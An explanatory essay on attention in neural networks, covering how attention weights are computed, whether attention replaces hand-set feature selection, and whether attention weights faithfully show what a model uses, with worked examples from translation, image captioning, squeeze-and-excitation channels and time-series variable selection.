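# Attention as input-dependent gating: what it replaces in feature selection, and whether its weights show what a model uses

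## What attention computes and what counts as explaining it

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that computes, for each input, a weight for each part of that input, and then averages the parts using those weights. It came out of machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added it to a network that translated English into French, so that it could draw on different English words for each French word it produced. Earlier networks had compressed the whole English sentence into one fixed-length vector, and they translated long sentences poorly. Attention is now the central component of large language models, and Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces the boom that followed ChatGPT back, "in some sense", to that translation project in Montreal.

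People have made two claims about attention. The first is that it replaces manual feature selection by choosing which features of the data a model uses and how strongly. The second is that we can see what the model used by reading the attention weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a mechanism could select features without its weights showing which ones the model used.

### From words and pictures to a weighted average

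Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, a program cuts the string into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table whose entries were adjusted in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its table held about 37,000 tokens for English and German together, with 512 numbers per token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used much the same method for images. Its model cuts each image into square patches, puts the pixel values of each patch in a list, and multiplies the list by a trained matrix to get a vector. A 512-by-512-pixel image cut into 16-by-16 patches becomes 1,024 vectors, which the network handles as it would token vectors. Attention on its own doesn't depend on the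 order of the vectors, so both designs also add a code for position to each one.

From the vector at each position the network computes three more, using three trained matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, attention compares that position's query with the key of every position. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), and it yields one number per pair of positions, the attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$:

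$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues stack all the queries, keys and values into matrices and write the same thing in one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors give larger scores. Large scores push softmax towards putting nearly all the weight on one position, which makes the training gradients almost vanish. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this.

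If three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 1, 2 and −1, the output is about 1.06. A position's contribution is the amount it adds to the output, which is 0.67 for position 1, 0.49 for position 2 and −0.09 for position 3. Position 1 has nearly three times the weight of position 2 but contributes only about a third more, because its value is smaller.

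Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, and three equal scores give a third each, however poorly every key matched the query. A weight of 0.67 therefore shows that a position scored higher than the others, but not whether anything there was relevant in absolute terms. Setting a position's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero and so excludes it entirely. Language models mask later words in this way so that they can't be used to predict earlier ones.

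### The two settings of the debate

Much of the early argument over attention as explanation concerns a single attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state from the current token and the previous state. A bidirectional one also processes the sentence backward and joins the two states at each position. Bahdanau's translator had this form, but it computed the attention scores with a small trained network instead of a dot product.

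*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studies classifiers in which an encoder produces one hidden state per word, attention averages the hidden states into one vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a prediction, such as that a film review is negative. Each review gets one set of weights, with one weight per word. A weight applies to a hidden state, which may already carry information from every other word in the review, so shading the heavily weighted words does not necessarily show the reason for the prediction. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also ran an encoder that computes each hidden state from its own word alone.

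A transformer has no recurrence and produces far more attention weights than a recurrent model with attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own matrices. The first transformer had six encoder layers with eight heads each, so its encoder alone produced 48 grids of attention weights for a single sentence. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Feed-forward layers between the attention layers transform each position separately.

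The residual stream, the running vector at each position, joins all this together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Every head computes its queries, keys and values from the stream and adds its result back in. The paper also shows that which positions a head draws on can be separated mathematically from what it takes from them. The attention weights describe only which positions it draws on. The head's contribution from a position is the weight times a transformed version of the vector there, so if the transformation shrinks that vector to almost nothing, the contribution is tiny even when the weight is large. The problem of mixed hidden states also applies here, since by the middle of a deep model the vector at a word's position contains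 information that earlier heads brought in from other positions.

### Gates, soft attention and hard attention

A gate is a computed number that multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes. Gates are older than attention. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent network, uses gates between 0 and 1 to control what enters its memory, what it erases and what it outputs. An attention weight is also a gate, applied to a value vector. Unlike LSTM gates, attention weights must sum to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes an image-captioning system that combines attention weights with a separate gate. The weights produce an average over image regions, and the gate, computed at each word, scales that whole average.

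The same system came in a soft version, which takes the weighted average, and a hard version, which treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location at random and uses only that location's vector. In the example above, soft attention outputs 1.06 every time, which is not the value at any of the three positions. Hard attention outputs 1 about two times in three, 2 about a quarter of the time, and −1 otherwise, averaging 1.06 over many draws. Nearly all attention in use is soft. Soft attention is smooth, so ordinary gradient training works on it directly, but a random draw has no gradient, so Xu and colleagues had to estimate one by sampling to train the hard version.

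### What "selection" can mean

Papers on attention often describe it as choosing. Bahdanau and colleagues say that their model "chooses a subset of these vectors adaptively", and Xu and colleagues write of "selecting a subset of all the feature vectors". Soft attention doesn't literally select a subset, because $e^{s}$ is positive for every finite score $s$ and every unmasked position therefore gets some weight. Read loosely, these descriptions combine three claims that should be considered separately.

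The weakest claim is that attention weights its inputs. This is true by definition, and it is equally true of linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient. Training sets each coefficient once, and it then stays the same for every case. This is best called learned fixed selection. In hand-set selection, a person instead decides which features the model sees or how much they count.

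A stronger claim is that attention is input-dependent gating, meaning that its weights depend on the input. This also holds by construction, because the scores are computed from the input's own vectors. The trained matrices are fixed after training, but the word "not" may get a weight of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.01 in the next. Whether this dependence is useful has to be tested, because a network can learn weights that barely vary, or perform just as well with equal ones.

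Researchers dispute how far attention weights show, in practice, what the output depended on. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) calls a weight "a direct indication" of how much its feature vector matters compared with the rest. The attention formula does not guarantee this. It determines how much of each value enters one average, but the output also depends on what the values contain, how they were computed, and what later layers do with the result.

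### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of that dispute is about what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often blurred together. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the model didn't use.

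Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's workings. If people could tell by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness cannot test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

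Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. One can test plausibility by asking people whether an explanation is convincing, but testing faithfulness requires an independent measure of what the output depended on, which is harder to get.

### Measuring what an output depends on

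Leave-one-out is the most direct measure. It deletes a token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace calculate this as half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities, so a prediction that goes from 90% negative to 70% negative has changed by 0.2.

Gradient importance is the derivative of the output with respect to an input token. It measures how steeply the output would change if the token's representation changed very slightly, rather than how much it would change if the token were deleted. Jain and Wallace compute it with the attention weights frozen, which leaves out any effect the token has by changing those weights.

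Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the input or the model, such as one attention head, and checking whether performance drops. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Leave-one-out is ablation applied to input tokens.

Activation patching overwrites a component's activation with its value from a run on another input, rather than with zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component with its saved Louvre version. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Zeroing the component would also have removed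 anything it carried about grammar or about the sentence being in English, so one could not have told which loss changed the output.

Patching runs in two directions. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, scores restoration as

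$$R = \frac{p - x}{c - x}$$

where $c$, $x$ and $p$ are the model's performance in the clean, the corrupted and the patched run, each measured against the clean prompt's correct answer. A patch that does nothing scores 0, and full recovery scores 1.

The three-position example shows why it is difficult to treat one of these measures as the truth and grade attention weights against it. The last three columns of the table show how much the output of 1.06 changes under different ways of removing a position. The average of the three values, 0.67, stands in for a dataset mean.

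| Position | Attention weight | Value | Value set to zero | Value set to the mean | Position deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.67 | −0.22 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2 | −0.49 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −1 | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

Zeroing ranks position 1 as the most important, while averaging ranks position 2 first. Deletion ranks position 1 last, even though it has two thirds of the weight, because softmax redistributes that weight among the remaining positions and the resulting average, 1.19, happens to be close to the original output. All three results are correct, but they differ because each method tests a different counterfactual.

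Gradients and removal each have a further problem in real networks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient measures the effect of only tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed, and the two effects agree only where the model is close to linear. Removing the word measures the larger change but can give the model an input unlike anything in its training, in which case the result reflects how it handles unfamiliar input. To address this, they train the model on masked text from the start so that missing tokens are familiar input.

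Redundancy is another difficulty. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either may change nothing, and leave-one-out then scores both at zero. The same happens inside models with what Heimersheim and Nanda describe as backup heads, which do little until someone ablates the head that normally does the job, and then make up for part of the loss. In one study they cite, the backup heads made up for about 70%, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was. Corrupting one component at a time misses both components when either is enough, and restoring one at a time misses both when both are necessary. The interpretation can also change with the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

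Jain and Wallace compare attention weights with leave-one-out and gradient measures, but say that neither measure should count as ground truth. They argue that consistent disagreement with several imperfect measures is still a reason for caution, and acknowledge that how much agreement would be enough is subjective.

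## The view that attention takes over hand-set feature selection

Before attention, engineers who built classifiers or translators decided in advance much of what the system would use, such as which measurements or words to include and how far back in a sentence to look. One view is that attention took over this work, so that a trained network now makes these choices separately for each input.

### What people set by hand

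In the older sense of the word, a feature is a column in a data table. A table of patients might have one column per gene, and a table of emails might have one column per word, with a count of how often the word appears in each email. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) surveyed ways to decide which columns to keep, at a time when there had come to be far too many. A gene-activity study typically had 6,000 to 60,000 columns and fewer than 100 patients. A text collection could contain hundreds of thousands of distinct words, which researchers might cut to 15,000 by removing the most common and the rarest. The first step in the survey's ten-step checklist is to use domain knowledge, if one has it, to construct better "ad hoc" features.

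In hand-set feature selection, someone had to choose which columns of the data the model would use. A filter chooses them before training, without reference to the model. The simplest filters score each column separately, for instance by its correlation with the answer, and keep the highest-scoring ones. A wrapper trains the model on one subset of columns after another and keeps the subset that predicts best. Filters are fast, but scoring columns separately can discard useful ones. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case with two columns of zeros and ones, where an example belongs to one class if the two entries match and to the other if they differ. The two columns together determine the class, but a filter that scores them separately discards both because neither carries any information about the class alone. A wrapper can find such a pair, but 40 columns have about a trillion subsets, so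 wrappers usually search by adding or removing one column at a time.

The term "hand-set" is slightly inaccurate for filters and wrappers, since both use the data to select columns. But a person picks the criterion and the search method, and the selected columns stay the same for every case the model later handles.

Language processing relied on feature templates. A template is a pattern, such as "the current word plus the previous word's part of speech", that a program fills in from the training text to produce thousands of features. Each task needed its own templates. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) says that researchers found useful representations "by engineering task-specific features", and argues that the resulting benchmark gains taught the field little about how to understand language.

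People are not especially good at this. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 study of film reviews, tried classifying reviews by counting words from a list that one person had proposed, with five positive words such as "dazzling" and five negative ones such as "hideous". The list got 58% of reviews right, where guessing would get 50%, and in three quarters of the reviews the positive and negative counts tied. A list of 14 items that a person chose with the help of simple word statistics reached 69%. It included "still", "?" and "!", which few people would think of unprompted. (The statistics covered the test reviews too, so 69% is flattering.)

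Engineers also fixed where in the input a model could get its information. An influential neural language model from 2003 predicted each word from a fixed number of preceding words. If that number is five, the sixth word back has no influence, however relevant it may be. In image processing, an engineer might divide every picture into the same grid, whatever the picture showed, and compute the same measurements in each cell. Brauwers and Frasincar trace attention to computer vision, where researchers hoped to save computation by processing only some regions of an image.

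### Three ways of weighting one sentence

The review "The trailer looked boring, but the film is great" recommends the film. Swapping "boring" and "great" gives "The trailer looked great, but the film is boring", which does not.

Hand-set selection fails on both reviews. The 14-item list in *Thumbs up?* includes "great" as a positive word and "boring" as a negative one, so each review gets one positive and one negative point, a tie.

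With learned fixed selection, a linear model fits one coefficient per word to labelled reviews. The lasso, a form of linear regression, also chooses among the words as it does this. It minimises

$$\sum_k (y_k - w \cdot x_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $x_k$ holds the word counts of review $k$, $y_k$ is its label (say +1 or −1) and $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises weight of any size. A word that reduces the error by less than its weight costs ends up with a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the model. Guyon and Elisseeff call methods that select during training "embedded". A person still has to choose $\lambda$, which controls how many words survive, but nobody has to judge "great" or "boring" individually.

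Suppose the fit gives "great" a weight of 1.0 and "boring" a weight of −1.3. Both reviews then score −0.3. Any model that adds up one fixed weight per word must score them alike, whatever the weights, because the two reviews contain exactly the same words.

Input-dependent gating can separate them. In an invented example, the two words keep their values of 1.0 and −1.3, and attention puts a weight of 0.7 on the opinion word after "but" and 0.1 on the one before it. The remaining 0.2 goes to neutral words with a value of zero.

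| Weighting | "… boring, but the film is great" | "… great, but the film is boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Learned fixed | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 |
| Input-dependent | 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.57 | 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 1.3 = −0.81 |

*An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems* (Hu, 2018) describes document classifiers that work roughly this way. They compare a single trained query vector, the same for every document, with the hidden state at each word. The weights vary between documents because the hidden states do. The example works only if those states reflect word order, which attention itself ignores. Otherwise "great" would get the same weight in both reviews and the scores would be equal again.

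An engineer could have solved the example without attention by adding a feature for "great somewhere after but". Guyon and Elisseeff recommend such combined features in their checklist for anyone who suspects that features interact. But a vocabulary of 15,000 words has 225 million ordered pairs, so the engineer must either guess which ones matter or find enough data to fit them all. Attention computes a weight for any combination that appears in the input, using matrices whose size does not depend on the number of possible pairs.

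So attention did not end hand-weighting in general. Linear models with fitted coefficients had already spared people from judging words one at a time, and learned word vectors then removed much of the need to design features. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* trained its network on about 852 million words of unlabelled text to avoid task-specific features, three years before attention appeared in translation. *Evaluating the Utility of Hand-crafted Features in Sequence Labelling* (2018) attributes the decline of feature engineering to ready-made word vectors, and notes that researchers turned to designing network architectures instead. The decline was still incomplete, since the same study improved a strong neural system for finding names in text by giving it hand-made linguistic features and training it to reproduce them as a side task.

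What attention adds to all this is weights that change with the input. Even that has a precedent.

### A weighted average from 1964

In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each proposed estimating an unknown value as a weighted average of known ones, with more weight on the known cases nearest to the new case. In the vocabulary of attention, the new case $q$ is the query, the known inputs $k_i$ are the keys, and the known outputs $v_i$ are the values:

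$$f(q) = \sum_i \frac{K(q,k_i)}{\sum_j K(q,k_j)}\, v_i, \qquad K(q,k) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(q-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that this is softmax attention with the score $-(q-k)^2/2\sigma^2$. Its example has two records, an input of 2 with output 10 and an input of 5 with output 20. For a new input of 4 and a $\sigma$ of about 0.71, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the estimate is about 19.5. With a $\sigma$ of 2, the weights are 0.41 and 0.59, and the estimate is about 15.9.

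A statistician has to choose $\sigma$, the width of the kernel. The textbook fits 40 noisy points with three widths. At 0.1 the curve fits the noise, at 2.0 it flattens towards the overall average, and at 0.5 it follows the true function closely except near the edges. The statistician can choose the width by leaving out each point in turn and checking how well the others predict it, but the same width applies to every query.

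Nadaraya-Watson regression used input-dependent weights before attention did. When the new input moves from 4 to 3, the record at 2 gets 95% of the weight. The novelty in attention is that training determines what counts as similar. A Gaussian kernel always ranks records by distance, so the best possible match for a query is a record identical to it. That is seldom the match needed in a sentence. Interpreting a verb may require its subject, which can be several words away and doesn't resemble a verb. Separate trained matrices for queries and keys allow a verb's query to match a noun's key.

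Weinberger and Tesauro automated part of this selection in 2007 by training the distance itself. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the idea with 200 generated records of five numbers each, of which only the first affects the answer. It fits one scale per number by gradient descent, and if a scale falls to zero, that number drops out of the distance. The scales select among the five numbers and stay fixed after training, while the kernel weights select among the 200 records and change with every query.

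Transformers divide the work in a similar way. Attention weights select among positions, while the trained matrices determine which aspects of the vector at each position affect the comparison and which get passed on. The matrices therefore largely do what Guyon and Elisseeff meant by feature selection, which is choosing columns, and their selection is learned but the same for every input (though other designs also gate individual channels or variables). Attention weights took over from windows, grids and kernel widths in determining where information comes from. Brauwers and Frasincar note that even the key and value matrices need not be learned, since a researcher can define them in advance, for instance by leaving the feature vectors unchanged.

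### What attention replaced in translation

Early neural translators represented the whole English sentence as a single vector, which in one common version was the encoder's last hidden state. Bahdanau and colleagues note that their model becomes the older one if its weighted average is always replaced by the last state of the encoder's forward pass. In gating terms, the older design had a hand-set weight of 1 on the final position and 0 on all the others, for every word of every sentence.

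In 2013, Graves built an intermediate design, a network that generates handwriting from text. It weighted the characters of the text with Gaussian kernels, much as in Nadaraya-Watson regression, but predicted the location and width of each kernel as it wrote. The location could only move forward, which is enough for handwriting but not for translation, where word order can change. For example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, with the noun first.

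Bahdanau and colleagues dropped the kernels and let a small trained network score every English position for every French word:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ is the state of the decoder, the half of the network that generates the French translation, just before it produces French word $i$, and $h_j$ is the encoder's state at English word $j$. $W$, $U$ and $v$ are learned in training. The vector $v$ reduces the result to a single score and is unrelated to the values in attention. Softmax and averaging then follow as usual, with the $h_j$ as the values. Training on translated sentences adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, without examples of which words correspond. In the "European Economic Area" example, the weights for "zone" fell mainly on "Area", and those for the next two French words moved back one English word at a time, to "Economic"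 and then "European".

The team compared the attention model with the older design on 3,003 test sentences, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. When both models had trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the older one scored 17.8 and the attention model 26.8. When trained on sentences of at most 30 words, the attention model scored 21.5, still higher than the older model trained on sentences of up to 50.

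The difference was clearest on long sentences. The older model's scores fell steeply as sentences grew, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. One test sentence defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit a patient to a hospital or medical centre for a diagnosis or procedure, "based on his status as a health care worker". The older model translated it correctly as far as the medical centre but then departed from its meaning, ending with a phrase that means "based on his state of health". The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

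Some of the nine-point gap may come from the attention model's better encoder, which read each sentence in both directions with 1,000 units for each, whereas the older model's encoder read it in one direction with 1,000 units in total. The results by length are harder to explain this way, because without attention a two-directional encoder would still have to fit a long sentence into one vector.

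Moses, a conventional translation system with many separately tuned components, relied on far more human tuning than the attention model. It scored 33.3 on the full test set, against 28.5 for a longer-trained attention model. On sentences without unknown words, the attention model scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6, a strong result for a kind of system that was only about a year old. The researchers had limited the neural models to the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, and this hand-set choice accounts for much of what the attention model lost on the full set. Moses had also been trained on an extra 418 million words of text.

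Attention lacks some of the benefits of feature selection. Guyon and Elisseeff list faster and cheaper predictors among the aims of selection: if a model leaves out a gene, no one has to measure it again. Attention needs every input to compute its weights. A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation takes 400 scores. Most sentences in translation had only 15 to 40 words, but Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledged that computing a score for every pair of words might limit the method's use in other tasks.

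### Kriuk's claim and his accounting rule

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, states the view in its most general form. The book is an independent, single-author theoretical monograph that reports no new experiments and does not represent a consensus in the field. Kriuk argues that progress in AI should mean fewer settings for people to choose. He calls these settings hyperparameters and defines them broadly, as anything that governs a system's behaviour and is fixed before the system processes its input. In his account, attention takes over a group of choices that earlier models left to people: "which features to use, with what weight, in what combination".

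The middle item fits best, because attention computes weights. "Which features" fits if a feature is a position in the input, but much less well if it is a column in a table. "In what combination" is only partly right for a single attention layer, because its designers chose to combine values by weighted average and the layer computes only the weights from the input. Stacking layers gives a network many more ways to combine information, but that ability comes from the whole network.

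Kriuk's accounting rule is more useful than the claim, because it offers a way to check it. A mechanism that spares people some choices usually brings settings of its own, so he counts both. A change that adds three settings and removes five is progress, and one that adds five and removes three is not. He doesn't allow the usual exemptions either. A default value inherited from a software library counts, because somebody once chose it. So do architectural choices, and he names the configuration of the attention mechanism among them. The work of designing the system counts too:

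$$\text{minimise}\quad \Phi(\mathcal{H}(S)) + \lambda\,\Phi(\mathcal{H}(D)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(S) \ge P_{\min}$$

$\mathcal{H}(S)$ is the set of choices built into the system, and $\mathcal{H}(D)$ is the set built into the procedure that produced it. $\Phi$ counts these choices, weighted by importance, and $P$ is performance, which must stay above a minimum. $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the lasso's $\lambda$, sets how heavily design choices count. If it were zero, a team could tune a system for months and still report that it needs no tuning. Kriuk's example of a failed absorption is a type of neural network with physical laws built into its training objective. Some versions spare the user one set of choices but require just as burdensome tuning of how strongly to enforce the physics.

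Applying the rule requires someone to decide how much each choice matters, and Kriuk concedes that this human decision can't be eliminated. The result also depends on which earlier method attention is compared with. An attention model removes thousands of decisions compared with hand-made word lists, but a linear model with fitted weights had already removed most of those. Compared with that linear model, attention means people no longer choose the window or the combined features, but they must make new choices, such as the number of heads and the size of the keys. Kriuk gives no count for attention. He says that well-designed mechanisms often pass his test, but insists that people apply it rather than assume the result.

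## How attention gates regions, channels, variables and layers

The attention in Bahdanau's translator gates the words of a sentence by multiplying each word's signal by a number computed from the input. Researchers have since applied the same operation to image regions, the channels of a vision network, the columns of a data table and the layers of a language model.

### Regions of an image

Most neural captioning systems before 2015 represented the whole picture as a single vector, as early translators had done with sentences. Xu and colleagues took their vectors from a lower layer of the vision network, which still preserves a 14-by-14 grid. This gave them 196 vectors $a_i$ of 512 numbers each, one per region. Before each word $t$ of the caption, a small trained network scores every region, using the region's vector and the current state $h_{t-1}$ of the LSTM that writes the caption. Softmax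 turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ti}$. In the soft version of the system, the LSTM then receives

$$z_t = \beta_t \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, a_i, \qquad \beta_t = \sigma\big(f(h_{t-1})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the weights $\alpha_{ti}$ sum to 1, they can shift emphasis between regions but can't reduce the emphasis on the whole image, which the extra gate $\beta_t$ can do. The network could use this gate when predicting a word like "of", which often follows from the words before it. Xu and colleagues noticed that the weights fell more on objects when they included the gate. One possible reason is that the weights no longer had to account for words the network can predict without the image.

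Xu and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the soft version:

$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

The penalty encourages each region to receive a total weight of about 1 over the caption. A ten-word caption has only ten units of weight to spread over 196 regions, so the penalty can't reach zero, and it is lowest when every region gets the same total. The penalty improved the captions, but it also makes the weights partly reflect the designers' preference for even coverage.

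They trained the hard version, which uses one randomly drawn region for each word, with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The network samples regions and calculates how probable the correct caption is given those regions. If the result is above a running average of recent results, training makes those regions more likely to be drawn again, and otherwise less likely. Because this training signal is noisy, they steadied it by rewarding the network for spreading its weights across regions and by replacing the random draw with the soft average about half the time.

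On COCO, a standard captioning dataset, the hard version scored 25.0 on BLEU and the soft version 24.3. Two earlier systems had scored 24.3 and 24.6, the second by combining several models. The improvement was larger on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, where the soft version scored 23.9 and the best earlier system 20.7. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of attention, because none of them includes a version of the model that weights all regions equally. Xu and colleagues suspected that the METEOR gain came partly from their training penalties and lower-level image vectors.

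### Channels of a vision network

A convolutional vision network slides small trained filters across an image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears, and each map is called a channel. Later layers combine the channels using weights that training has fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, added a gate for each channel that depends on the image. For a channel $u_c$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the steps are

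$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} u_c(i,j), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde u_c = s_c\, u_c$$

The first step, the "squeeze", averages each channel into one number. The second passes the list of averages through two small layers. The first layer usually shortens the list to a sixteenth of its length, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the second layer restores the length. A sigmoid turns the results into gates $s_c$, and the last step multiplies each channel by its gate. The gates are useful because they depend on the image. If a gate were constant, training could get the same effect by rescaling the filter that produces the channel.

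Hu, Shen and colleagues tested the block on ImageNet, where a network assigns photographs to 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. Adding the blocks to a standard 50-layer network cut this error from 7.48% to 6.62% and increased computation by 0.26%. A 101-layer network without the blocks reached 6.52% but needed about twice the computation.

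The team also tested a variant with the same number of parameters that computed the gates separately at each location, without averaging over the image. The plain network's first guess was wrong for 23.30% of images, the variant's for 22.93% and the full block's for 22.28%. Most of the gain therefore depended on information from the whole image.

In early layers, images of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs produced nearly the same average gate values, while in later layers the values differed by class. Near the end of the network, most gates in one block were close to 1, so multiplying by them changed almost nothing. In line with those values, removing all the gating blocks from the last stage raised top-5 error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

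*Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) adapts the squeeze-and-excitation block and also considers a lighter form, in which each gate depends only on the averages of a few neighbouring channels. With 256 channels, the lighter form uses five weights, compared with 8,192 for the two small layers it replaces. Both forms of the standard block apply a channel's gate equally at every location in the image.

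### Gates that compete and gates that do not

Hu, Shen and colleagues chose a sigmoid so that the network could emphasise several channels at once. Softmax makes that difficult because its outputs must sum to one. The table compares the two functions on the same scores.

| Scores | Softmax gates | Sigmoid gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.50 |
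| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | all above 0.999 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | all below 0.001 |

Raising the second score from 1 to 2 cuts the first softmax gate from 0.67 to 0.47, although the first input is unchanged, while the first sigmoid gate stays at 0.88. Sigmoid gates can also all open or all close together, as in the last two rows, where softmax gives the same weights as before. A sigmoid gate of 0.001 nearly blocks the signal, but a softmax gate of 0.001 may only mean that there were a thousand equally good inputs. When none of the inputs is useful, the softmax weights must still sum to 1, and in language models that weight often goes to an attention sink.

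Softmax has an advantage over sigmoid gates when the network sums the gated inputs. A softmax-weighted sum is an average, so its scale stays about the same for ten words or ten thousand. With sigmoid gates, the sum can grow with the number of inputs. Squeeze-and-excitation avoids this problem because it rescales the channels without summing them.

Whether a gate helps can depend on its activation function. When Hu, Shen and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the error rose to 23.47%, slightly higher than with no gates. A network can also use both kinds of gate, as Xu's captioner does.

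### Columns of a data table

The gates most like traditional feature selection work on columns of data. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for forecasts such as a shop's sales over the next month. The inputs might include past sales, customer numbers, holiday dates and the shop's location. Forecasters usually don't know in advance which of these matter, and many earlier networks joined them all.

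Their variable selection network first turns each variable $j$ at time $t$ into a vector $x_{tj}$. It then computes one weight per variable:

$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(x_t, c)\big), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\, f_j(x_{tj})$$

Here $x_t$ is all the variables' vectors joined end to end, and $c$ summarises facts that don't change over time, such as the location. A small trained network $g$ produces the scores, and a separate small network $f_j$ processes each variable before the averaging. The weight on customer numbers can therefore differ between shops or change on a holiday.

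These weights don't measure a variable's whole effect on the output, because $g$ receives all the variables and each one can change the weights of the others. A holiday marker could have a weight of 0.01, and so seem hardly to matter, yet still shift most of the weight from past sales to customer numbers.

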